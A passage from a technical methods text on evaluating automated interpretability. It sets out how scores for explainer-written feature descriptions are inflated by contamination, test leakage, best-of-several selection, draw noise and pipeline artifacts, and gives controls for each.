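$S_{\text{prior}}$ should be close to zero, since the explainer has no specific information about the feature. $S_{\text{text}} - S_{\text{prior}}$ is the contribution of knowing which passages activate the feature, and $S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{text}}$ is the contribution of the activations themselves. If the explainer produces "American football" from five unmarked football passages and "the position of tight end" from the marked ones, the second difference should be large. If that difference is near zero on most features, the explainer is describing the topic of the passages and guessing the rest from what it expects.

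The text-only description needs as much care as the real one, or the comparison will make the method look better than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, rewording a question without changing its meaning lowered performance on one fact category by as much as 60%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32 phrasings to address this. One of its tests measures whether a verbalizer can reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The subject model also answers from the essay itself, under every phrasing, to check that the test requires more than ordinary reading.

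Conflicts between the explainer's knowledge and the subject model's could lower a feature's score. For example, the subject model with the shuffled facts might have a feature for people from France that fires on Mohammad Aziz and other names that don't sound French. An explainer that sees only sentences containing these names couldn't find the pattern. It might write "personal names" and get a low score. With a subject model trained on ordinary facts, the same explainer would see French-sounding names and describe the feature correctly. Both features are equally interpretable to someone who knows what each model was taught.

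This would bias the dictionary claim. A model trained on hospital records could score lower than one trained on web text partly because the explainer lacks information about such records.

Shared knowledge also doesn't help a verbalizer that can't read the vectors. When Ministral verbalized Llama's activations with LIT, it averaged 0.08 on the six fact categories, although it could answer 0.68 of the questions from the text. This agrees with the privileged-access results for explainers that read feature vectors. An explainer that reads passages doesn't need to interpret vectors, so shared knowledge can help it with any subject model.

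### Scorers that bypass the explanation

A scorer can also rely on its training instead of the description it receives as evidence. The best study of this, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), examines text classifiers rather than features. The classifiers sort film reviews by sentiment, biographies by occupation or short texts by emotion. Language models acting as simulators receive an explanation of a classifier and then predict its labels for new texts. A good explanation should improve the predictions.

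Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had labelled correctly, and half were ones it had got wrong. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. Given only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if a simulator matched all of the classifier's correct labels, reaching 0.7 would require it to match a share $x$ of the errors such that

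$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times x = 0.7, \qquad x = 0.4$$

So the simulators made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without being told anything about it. Poché and colleagues used well-known datasets and say they did not work around contamination. But memorized true labels can't explain this result, because they would pull the score towards 0.5. More likely, the same ambiguous texts mislead both models, or some of the "true" labels are wrong and both models give the better answer.

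Adding explanations changed little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", yet both averaged 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most clearly on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did less well without them. Poché and colleagues say these results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. They also tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, and one of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, did not follow the pattern.

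An earlier version of the test tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The simulator then has to work out what Class_1 means, so an explanation that reveals the meaning helps it a lot. To show this, Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that only named the class, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon", and contained no information about how the classifier worked. These outscored every real explanation method. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms reveal the same thing.

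Feature scoring is less open to the first shortcut because predicting a particular neuron's activations is not a public task. Without a description, the scorer can only make general guesses, for instance that names activate features more than commas do. The second shortcut has a close parallel in detection. Suppose a feature fires on the "v." in the names of court cases, and the negative items are random web pages. The scorer can pick out the positive passages from the description "legal documents", even though that description doesn't identify what the feature responds to. Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the cases where the classifier errs, because general knowledge fails there. For this feature, the equivalent would be legal passages without a case name.

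The warning about hiding names also applies to features. An evaluator might replace the famous names in a passage with invented ones so that the explainer can't recognise it. The replacements must look the same in activating and non-activating passages, or the scorer can learn to spot them. The evaluator must also run the subject model on the altered passage, since the activations will have changed.

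### Whether agreement among explainers is evidence

When there is no true description to compare against, agreement between several independent explainers can seem like a reason to trust a description. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this agreement into a score. It treats language models like the human coders in qualitative research, who label the same interviews separately and then compare results. Three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, described 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B.

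The method splits each description into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings into clusters. If explainer $e$ wrote $p_e$ phrases, each has weight $1/p_e$, so a long description counts no more than a short one. For $N$ explainers, with $|E_k|$ of them represented in cluster $C_k$, the consensus score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1} \sum_{(e,j) \in C_k} \frac{1}{p_e}$$

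where $j$ numbers an explainer's phrases. Suppose the first explainer writes "missing things", the second "absence; legal citations", and the third "court names", and that only the first two phrases are close enough to cluster. That cluster has two of the three explainers and a total weight of 1.5, so it contributes ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. Phrases that only one explainer wrote contribute nothing, and the consensus score is 0.75/3 = 0.25. If the third explainer had written "omissions" instead, and it had joined the cluster, the score would have been 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

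This formula doesn't use activations, so three explainers that give the same wrong explanation get a perfect score. Human coders can share biases too, but these explainers were probably trained on much of the same web text.

A made-up example shows how much shared guesses can weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose each of three explainers describes 60% of features correctly and otherwise picks one of ten wrong descriptions at random. If they work independently, all three agree on the right description for 21.6% of features ($0.6^3$) and on the same wrong one for 0.064% ($0.4^3/10^2$), so when they agree they are right 99.7% of the time. Now suppose that on 30% of features all three ignore the activations and give the same guess from general knowledge, which is also right 60% of the time. They then agree on the right description for $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.216 \approx 0.33$ of features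 and on a wrong one for $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.00064 \approx 0.12$. When they agree, they are now right only 73% of the time, although each explainer is as accurate as before.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may reflect shared biases, and they add detection, fuzzing and a third score as a second check. They also had three human experts sort the features by how well the descriptions fitted. One expert couldn't find a pattern in the passages for feature 582 and tried the consensus phrase, "careful examination of records", but rejected it after rereading the passages and finding several that didn't fit. Another expert, who read the consensus before the passages, later reversed three judgments. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend looking at the evidence first.

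The scores were not a reliable second check either. Fixed score thresholds put 58% of the features with no coherent pattern into the "well-explained" group. The threshold for that group was lenient, since it passed features with an average score above 0.35 when guessing gives 0.5. One of the researchers assigned the correct categories, consulting another language model's reasoning, so the 58% is approximate.

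Poché and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about agreement between models in general. Three of their simulators gave the same answer about 85% of the time, in a setting where much of the performance came from solving the task directly. An evaluator using consensus can measure how much of it comes from shared expectations by having the same explainers describe the same passages without activations. If the consensus score is 0.6 with activations and 0.5 without, most of the agreement does not depend on the activations.

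### Tests with new, invented or separate data

Using passages written after both models' training ended rules out recognition and takes little work. If the subject model is Llama-3.1-8B and the explainer is Claude Opus 4.1, the passages should date from well after March 2025, the later of the two stated cut-offs. Recent pages often quote or reprint older text, so the evaluator should search for long strings that match older text and drop the passages that contain them.

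A lower score on the new passages could also mean that they are harder. Adding a third model as a second explainer can separate this possibility from recognition. Claude Opus 4.1 may have read passages from 2024, but the subject model has not, and neither has Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, which has a stated cut-off of October 2023. If both explainers' scores fall by 0.05 between passages from 2024 and passages from late 2025, the text is the cause. If Claude's score falls by 0.05 and Mistral's does not change, recognition is a plausible cause.

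New passages don't prevent guessing, because an article about football written last week still suggests a football feature. To prevent it, the evaluator needs cases where the evidence contradicts what the explainer would expect. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the verbalizer and the subject model would give different answers. If the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the activations, that shows it is reading them. An evaluator could do the same for features by collecting the explainer's guesses from unmarked passages, keeping the features where those guesses score badly, and measuring how much the activations improve the descriptions. The evaluator should rescore the guesses on fresh passages, because some will have scored badly by chance and would seem to improve regardless of what the explainer did.

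Li and colleagues also propose using training cut-offs to find facts that only the subject model could have learned. The same method can find facts that only the explainer could have learned. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, so it can't have a feature for the COVID-19 pandemic. If one of its neurons fires on "corona" in passages about beer and the sun, and the explanation mentions a virus, the explainer has added a fact that the subject model never learned.

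Subject models trained on invented facts give the evaluator the most control. The shuffled design works best for features if the explainer receives passages that state the false facts, such as biographies of a French Mohammad Aziz, so that the evidence in the prompt contradicts what the explainer expects. The evaluator then counts how many descriptions match the passages and how many match the stereotype. LIT, which received only activations, matched the false facts about country 3% of the time and the stereotype 94% of the time. An explainer that relies on its evidence should match the passages much more often than the stereotype.

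The evaluator should first ask the subject model about the invented facts and drop those it didn't learn. Fine-tuning only on invented facts may make them unusually easy to find in the activations. Mixing in ordinary chat reduces this risk, and it made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues estimate that each of their main subject models took at least 96 GPU-hours to train, so this test suits someone validating a method more than someone labelling one dictionary.

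The remaining test compares explainers with different, documented training data. When the data is public, researchers can look up each test passage and compare scores on passages in the explainer's training data with scores on similar passages outside it. Finding two capable models with no training data in common is much harder. EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo models both have public training data, but both datasets include Wikipedia and large amounts of web text.

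A more practical approach is to create the difference. The evaluator takes two copies of one explainer and trains one further on collection A and the other on collection B, for example court judgments and medical papers. The subject models are two small models, one trained on each collection. If $S_{XY}$ is the score of the explainer trained on $X$ for the subject model trained on $Y$, the benefit of shared training data is

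$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\big]$$

If explainer A scores 0.42 on subject model A and 0.33 on subject model B, and explainer B scores 0.38 and 0.35, the benefit of shared training data is ½[(0.42 − 0.38) + (0.35 − 0.33)] = 0.03. Differences in the explainers' overall quality and in the difficulty of the two subject models cancel out.

Some of that 0.03 would be legitimate, because training on medical papers helps an explainer interpret the words in the passages. To separate this benefit from guessing, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with the activations assigned to the wrong tokens in the explainer's prompt, while still scoring against the true activations. Knowledge that helps an explainer interpret the activations should then stop helping. If most of the 0.03 remains, it comes from the passages and the explainer's own expectations.

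## Keeping examples, prompts and label selection apart from the test

Even if an explainer learned nothing relevant in training, its score can be too high because information about the test enters the evaluation. Test passages can end up in the explainer's prompt, or the prompt's worked examples can describe test features. Evaluators can also revise a prompt until it suits the test features, or keep whichever description happened to score best. Evaluators can check for these problems in their own files, so they are much easier to find and correct than contamination in the explainer's training data.

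### Test passages that the explainer has seen

The clearest known case is delphi, EleutherAI's current pipeline, which gives the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. Chen traced this overlap to a random seed. Delphi draws passages at random for the explainer and again for the test, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed for both draws, so the generator produces the same numbers each time. Chen noticed this while copying the sampler for another analysis and did not measure its effect on scores.

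That effect depends on how much more readily the scorer accepts passages that the explainer has seen. If the explainer saw a share $s$ of the activating test passages, the reported acceptance rate is

$$a = s\,a_{\text{seen}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the explainer saw 10 of the 50 activating passages in the test, and the scorer correctly accepts 0.90 of those and 0.80 of the new ones. The reported rate is then 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82, when it should be 0.80. Balanced accuracy rises by half as much, 0.01, because half of it comes from non-activating passages, which the explainer normally doesn't see.

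This calculation assumes that all 50 examples activate the feature, which Chen does not specify. EleutherAI's 2024 tests used 50 activating passages. If only 25 of the 50 were activating and included all ten shared passages, $s$ would be 0.4, the reported rate 0.84, and balanced accuracy 0.02 too high. Even if the scorer accepted every shared passage, balanced accuracy would be 0.02 too high with 50 activating examples and 0.04 too high with 25.

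An overlap of this size can't make a bad description look good, but it could reverse the order of two explainers with similar scores. An explainer that writes narrow descriptions, such as "the Danube", benefits more when the test reuses passages it was shown. Simulation scores may be more sensitive to overlap, because a few strong activations contribute most of the correlation.

An evaluator can find overlap by comparing every explainer prompt with the test items for the same feature. A search for identical passages can miss overlap, because a pipeline may cut two different windows from one sentence. It is safer to record the document and position of each passage, or to search for any run of about ten shared tokens. Using different seeds doesn't guarantee separation, since two independent draws of ten passages from a pool of 100 have one passage in common on average.

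Papers do not always give enough detail for a reader to check whether the explainer's examples overlap with the test items. Van der Ben and colleagues describe both the explainer's examples and the positive detection items as the ten sequences that activate the feature most strongly, but they also call the scoring sequences held-out. If the two sets come from separate parts of the text, there is no overlap, but if they are the same ten sequences, $s$ is 1.

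The simplest way to prevent overlap is to divide the documents before searching them for strong activations, so that the explainer's passages and the test passages never come from the same document. For a finished run, the evaluator can delete the shared items and recompute the score from the stored answers, without calling a model again. The evaluator can also use those answers to measure how much the overlap mattered, by comparing acceptance rates for passages the explainer saw and new ones. With 500 features and delphi's sample sizes, this would give about 5,000 seen and 20,000 new activating passages, enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. The passages compared should have similar activation strength, because strong examples are easier to recognise.

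Sometimes the overlap is part of the test's design. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini group features by meaning. The features came from attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence one another as it predicts the next word. A language model summarised the feature descriptions in each group. Another received the summary and ten feature descriptions, and had to find the one that belonged to the group. That description had already been used to help write the summary.

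Random groups show roughly how much this overlap helps. Their members have little in common, so a summary of one group should be nearly useless, yet the model found the right description 22.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The groups from Patel and colleagues' method scored at least 80.8%, so the overlap explains only a small part of their result. Leaving the test description out of the summary would remove the doubt.

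### Worked examples taken from test features

Explainer prompts often include worked examples, each with some passages, their activations and a good description. Scorer prompts also include examples, such as the passages about tight ends in Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt. If an example comes from a test feature, the prompt reveals that feature's description. An example from a near-duplicate feature reveals almost as much, so removing only the test feature from the examples isn't enough.

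Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, documented this mistake in medical research. They used a language model to label what happened in 21 recorded consultations between surgeons and the families of children with scoliosis, for example when someone discussed the risks of an operation. One version of the prompt included four labelled examples from the other recordings. Two of the 19 patients had two recordings each, and for three of those four recordings, the prompt contained an example from the same patient's other recording.

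Excluding examples by patient stopped this leak but left a second one. The researchers stored the language model's answers and used them to train a second model, which they tested on one patient at a time. When they tested it on patient A, it had been trained on the stored answers for patient B, and the prompt that produced those answers may have contained A's labelled examples. This happened in 3 of the 19 rounds of testing. Modenesi and colleagues left the affected results out of their main findings and did not estimate how much either leak had changed the results. They recommend choosing the examples again in every round, using only that round's training patients.

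For dictionary features, a group of near-duplicates corresponds to a patient, and each feature in the group corresponds to a recording. The problem with stored answers can also arise, for instance when someone fine-tunes an explainer on descriptions that an earlier model wrote from a prompt containing worked examples. If one of those examples came from a test feature, that feature's description may have influenced the training data, even though the feature itself isn't in the training set.

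With randomly chosen test features, fixed worked examples rarely do much harm. Suppose a prompt has three examples from a dictionary of 131,000 features, and each of the three has 30 near-duplicates. That makes 93 exposed features, and a random test of 500 features would include

$$500 \times \frac{93}{131{,}000} \approx 0.4$$

of them on average. The risk is greater when people choose both the examples and the test features by hand, since they tend to pick the same clear cases. It is greatest when a prompt retrieves the most similar solved features for each new one. Many of the prompts would then contain a near-duplicate, and the explainer could simply copy its description.

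An evaluator can avoid most of this contamination by inventing the worked examples or taking them from a different subject model. After a run, the evaluator can also search the new descriptions for phrases from the worked examples. If "tight end" appears in descriptions of features unrelated to football, the explainer is copying from its prompt.

### Prompts revised on the features they are tested on

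A prompt can carry information about test features even if it has no worked examples. Someone who notices the mistaken "2001" in the description of the "2000" neuron might add an instruction not to list similar numbers. The instruction may help in general, but they can no longer use that neuron's score to test whether it does.

Papers often don't make clear whether this happened. Patel and colleagues say that they tuned their instructions for describing features that promote a particular next word, but they do not say in the main text which features they used for tuning. Their grouping instructions illustrate how broad a group should be with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One of their tests consists of 100 questions of this kind, and their method found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. They may therefore have had this task in mind when they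 wrote the instructions. Their follow-up experiment is less open to this doubt. Suppressing the group for the intermediate step made the correct answer less likely, which shows that the group affected the subject model's output.

Van der Ben and colleagues print their prompts in full but don't explain how they chose them or which features they used to do so. The simulation prompt also calls for one number per text, although they define simulation as a prediction for every token, so it is unclear which version produced the scores. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that they developed and tested all their methods on the same recordings, and that their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty this adds.

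The wording that works best on one set of features may not work best on another. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, as a simulator. It rated how well each token fitted the description, on a scale with 2, 4 or 10 levels. These are the mean simulation scores:

| Scale | 49 dictionary features | 400 GPT-2 XL neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.502 | 0.18 |
| 4 levels | 0.497 | 0.191 |
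| 10 levels | 0.476 | 0.197 |

An evaluator who chose the scale using the 49 features would have picked the one that did worst on the neurons. The differences on the 49 features may be due to chance, and the two sets used different kinds of passages. But someone tuning a prompt on a few dozen features faces the same uncertainty.

How much tuning can inflate a score depends mainly on the number of features. In Chen's comparison of Jev with GPT-4 on the 400 neurons, the standard error of the difference was 0.0061. This implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across neurons, or about 0.09 for each simulator if both contributed equally. Suppose ten prompts are equally good on average and their scores vary as much from feature to feature. The best of ten such averages is typically 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With 20 features, that is

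$$1.54 \times \frac{0.09}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.03$$

which is as large as the improvement that Lee and colleagues got from a plainer prompt format. With 400 features it is only 0.007.

This calculation is for ten prompts written in advance. Someone who reads the failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them can overfit faster, because each revision uses details of individual features. An evaluator can check an existing prompt by running its first and final versions on features that nobody looked at during the revisions. If the final version's advantage is much smaller on these features than on the original ones, the rest of the improvement was specific to the original features.

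### Keeping the best of several descriptions

Many explainers write several descriptions per feature and keep the one with the highest score. This is a reasonable way to find a good description, but the highest score is too high to report because it usually reflects chance as well as the description's quality.

Suppose an explainer writes $k$ descriptions whose true score is $\mu$, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the winner is

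$$\mu + m_k\,\sigma$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For five descriptions, $m_5 \approx 1.16$. If all five have a true score of 0.30 and the noise is 0.08, the winner will score about 0.39 on average, although it is no better than the others.

The inflation is smaller when all the descriptions face the same test passages. An easy set of passages raises all five scores together, and this shared luck doesn't help any of them win. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the expected winning score becomes

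$$\mu + m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large:

| Descriptions per feature | Expected best, independent noise | Expected best, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Comparing candidate labels on the same passages is fairer than giving each label different ones, but the reported score for the winning label still needs to come from new passages.

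In practice, some descriptions really are better, so selection also brings a genuine improvement. If the true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the noise is independent, the winner's expected score divides into

$$\mu + m_k\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} + m_k\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The middle term is the real improvement from selection, and the last is the part of the score due to luck. With $\tau$ = 0.06, $\sigma$ = 0.08 and five descriptions, the winner has an expected true score of 0.34 and an expected reported score of 0.42. Selection raises the true score by 0.04 and inflates the reported score by a further 0.07.

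Chen's data give an idea of how reliable such choices are. Neuronpedia had 105 descriptions for 49 of the features in the study, usually two per feature. Jev scored every description on two sets of passages, and Chen repeatedly split each set in half to see whether the same description scored highest in both halves. The top description differed 25% of the time for one set and 31% for the other, compared with about 52% for random choices. The winners were better than random picks, but some won only because of the passages in that half.

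Selecting the best of several outputs doesn't always cause a leak. Choi and colleagues kept the best of 50 descriptions for each neuron, but used them only to train explainers that they tested on other neurons. In the Patchscopes evaluation, however, making 32 attempts per question raised the reported average.

To check a published score, a reader needs to know how many candidate descriptions each feature had and whether the reported score is the same one used to choose among them. Someone with the data can score the chosen descriptions on new passages and see how far the scores fall. Without new passages, they can choose descriptions using half of the old passages and score them on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

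### How much scores vary between draws and corpora

The noise of 0.08 in the example above may be too low for small evaluations. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when only the source of the passages or the random draw changes. They aimed for about 250 features in each of two subject models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash was the explainer in these comparisons and the scorer throughout the study.

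For the first comparison, the same features were described and scored on four text collections: C4, Wikipedia, code from GitHub, and the Pile, which had supplied the training text for both dictionaries. Each collection contributed 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. On Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 on code to 0.705 on the Pile, while the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 on the Pile to 0.688 on code. An evaluator who chose the collection after seeing these scores could therefore report a higher score under either method, by choosing the Pile for simulation or code for detection.

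In the second comparison, they kept to the Pile and made five random draws per feature, each with ten of the 100 sequences that activated it most strongly. Every draw led to a new description and a new score. These were the means:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
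| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The simulation score on Pythia averages 0.19 over all five draws, so reporting only draw 2 would have more than doubled it. The detection score hardly changed between draws, so it is much harder to inflate by choosing a draw.

The simulation means differ too much to come from independent random draws. An average over more than 200 features should vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, and there is no reason for two unrelated models to rank the draws in the same order. Something probably affected all the features in a draw together, such as a shared seed that selected the same ranks in the same order for every feature. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability to the test sequences and do not discuss this pattern. Until someone explains it, their simulation results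 are better used as evidence that a single draw can mislead than as an estimate of how much scores normally vary between random draws.

Both the averages and the set of highest-scoring features changed. A shared cause might explain why the averages moved, but it would not by itself change which features scored highest. For simulation, the lists of the top ten features from two draws overlapped no more than two random lists would. Rewording the descriptions changed the ranking much less.

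The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the draw effect. According to the text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, but an appendix table gives 50%, with only 2% for the autoencoder's design.

One Pythia feature shows how much selection can inflate a score when scores are this noisy. In all five draws, the explainer gave almost the same description, which was about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177, with an average of 0.26. Keeping the highest-scoring draw would have raised the score 0.47 above that average without improving the description. The detection score was 0.65 in every draw.

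Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws and checking whether the features keep their relative scores before comparing dictionaries. An evaluator who reports an average should fix the number of draws in advance and include all of them.

### Dividing the features and passages in advance

Separating features by purpose prevents most of these leaks, provided the evaluator does it before writing any prompts. For a large dictionary, the division might look like this:

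| Set | Features | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt work | 100 | Writing and revising prompts, choosing worked examples, reading individual failures |
| Selection | 200 | Choosing between finished prompts or explainers, setting the number of descriptions per feature and any score threshold |
| Report | 400 | One run of the chosen pipeline |

The features should be a random sample, and near-duplicates should stay in the same set. A report set of 400 features gives a reasonably precise average. On Chen's sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the standard error of GPT-4's mean simulation score was 0.010.

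Dividing the features doesn't solve the best-of-several problem, because the explainer still has to choose a description for each feature in the report set. The passages for those features also need to be split into three groups, each from different documents. For example, the explainer might write its descriptions from 10 activating passages and choose between them using another 20, with 20 more used for the reported score. The last two groups also need non-activating passages.

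Fifty activating passages are hard to find for a feature that rarely fires. In van der Ben and colleagues' 10,000 sequences from the Pile, 258 Pythia features had at least one activating sequence, but only 143 had at least ten. Dropping features with too few passages would restrict the result to those that fire often, which may be easier or harder to describe. Searching more text is better and requires running only the subject model and the autoencoder.

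To compare dictionaries, an evaluator needs three separate sets for each one and should develop the prompt using all the dictionaries equally. Otherwise, the prompt may suit the features of the dictionary the evaluator worked on most.

Neurons used in a pilot study belong in the prompt-work set. Chen first compared Jev with GPT-4 on 40 neurons, then fixed the main test and the wording of its possible outcomes before running all 400 neurons, including the original 40. Jev's lead was 0.0373 with the pilot neurons and 0.0387 without them, so including them did not inflate it. Reporting both figures was a good way to check this, although excluding the pilot neurons from the start would have been simpler.

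Readers can check the separation only if the evaluator publishes the feature numbers in each set, the source documents for each group of passages, and the number of prompts and descriptions tried. Van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist covers the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer's version and a measure of stability, but none of the items above.

If the evaluator changes the prompt after seeing the results on the report set, those 400 features have been used to develop the prompt, and the next reported score needs 400 new ones. A dictionary with 131,000 features has enough to replace them many times, but a hand-picked set of 50 well-known neurons can serve as a report set only once.

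## Running controls that do not depend on the description

The checks so far concern where a description came from, which matters only if the score depends on the description. If a scorer can reach 0.97 on fuzzing just from the way the pipeline marks its passages, an explainer that has memorized every published description can add at most 0.03. A comparison of exposed and unexposed features will then find almost no difference, and the evaluator might conclude that the explainer is uncontaminated even though the test could hardly have detected contamination.

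An evaluator should therefore first measure how well one can answer the scoring questions without the description. Chen did this for several public pipelines using explanation-free rules, which are based only on how a pipeline built its test items. These rules need no calls to a language model, so the control costs almost nothing.

### Answering from the marks

Neuronpedia stores the passages, activations and answers from past fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random features from a GPT-2 small dictionary, each with 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages, and 1,001 runs in which language models had scored their descriptions. The position of the marks gives away the right answer because of how the pipeline builds these items:

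1. For an activating passage, the pipeline finds the token where the feature fires most strongly and keeps the eight tokens on either side. The peak should then be the ninth of 17 tokens, and it was in 91.3% of activating passages.
2. The pipeline marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. This almost always includes the ninth token.
3. A non-activating passage has no activations to mark, so the pipeline picks positions at random. But it resets its random number generator each time, so it picks the same positions in every passage, and the ninth is almost never one of them.

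Answering yes whenever the centre token has a mark gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which had the descriptions, averaged 0.838.

The number of marks is also a cue. The pipeline gives each non-activating passage as many marks as the activating passages have active tokens on average, but in activating passages it marks only the strongly active tokens. Non-activating passages therefore average 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9, and a rule that uses only this count scores 0.969.

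Neuronpedia does not record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had run. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those positions varied at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The count rule doesn't depend on positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

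Other pipelines have different cues. EleutherAI's delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it marks the token three quarters of the way through every non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so answering no whenever that token has a mark is nearly always right.

| Items | Rule using one position | Rule using the number of marks | Language models with descriptions |
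|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |
| delphi, centred passages | 0.994 | 0.935 | – |

The Gemma figures come from only 12 features, and Chen chose the position for the last row after seeing the data. Still, each change to how a pipeline crops its passages left at least one cue, so evaluators need to run these rules on their own items. Detection avoids the problem because it shows no marks.

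There is also a limit on what any rule of this kind can score. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of the marks on positive and negative items. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Then

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

for every rule that uses only the marks. If a rule says yes on a share $q_+$ of positive items and $q_-$ of negative ones, its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(1 + q_+ - q_-)$, and $q_+ - q_-$ cannot exceed TV. With delphi's default setting, the token described above has a mark in 100% of negative items and 4.3% of positive ones. For rules that check only this token, TV is 0.957 and the limit is about 0.978, which is what Chen's rule scored.

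If the two distributions are the same, TV is zero and every such rule scores 0.5. An evaluator can make them the same by copying onto each non-activating passage the marks from a random activating passage of the same length for the same feature. Chen derived this method but did not build or score such items. A scorer could still use the text to tell the passages apart, because copied marks may often land on commas or words like "the", which are unlikely targets for most features.

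### Answering from the order of the passages

Simulation does not use marks, but OpenAI's release lists the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly before the random ones. Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every other token. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule had an average score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

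The rule works because most of the strong activations are in those passages, even though it cannot tell which tokens they are on. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on $n$ of 640 tokens, all in the first half. The rule then scores

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{640 - n}}$$

which is about 0.23 for 31 active tokens, or roughly six per passage. A feature that fires only once per passage would give it 0.09.

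GPT-4 never saw this order, so it did not use the cue. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, which favours the rule. The result matters because a simulator can legitimately get the same benefit just by recognising which passages are on the right subject, without finding the right tokens. A simulator that knew each passage's true average activation, and nothing about its tokens, would score 0.288.

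To see how much of a score comes from this, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_b\sqrt{v\,\hat v}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, so it measures skill at finding tokens within a passage. $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages, weighted by passage length. $v$ is the between-passage share of the variance in the true activations, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions.

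About 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 on these neurons came from telling passages apart, and only 0.010 came from finding tokens. Jev had no lead in rank correlation, where it averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 averaged 0.083. Reporting $r_w$ beside the usual score lets readers see such differences.

### Natural windows

Centred passages also make simulation too easy. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are at a centre, and $\kappa$ the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. If a feature fires only at centres, predicting 1 there and 0 elsewhere scores

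$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

With 20 equal activations and five passages with no activations, $\pi = 1/17$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, so the score is 0.89. On Neuronpedia's real passages, where features also fire on other tokens, the rule averaged 0.732. With the descriptions, Jev scored 0.478 on the 49 features Chen tested.

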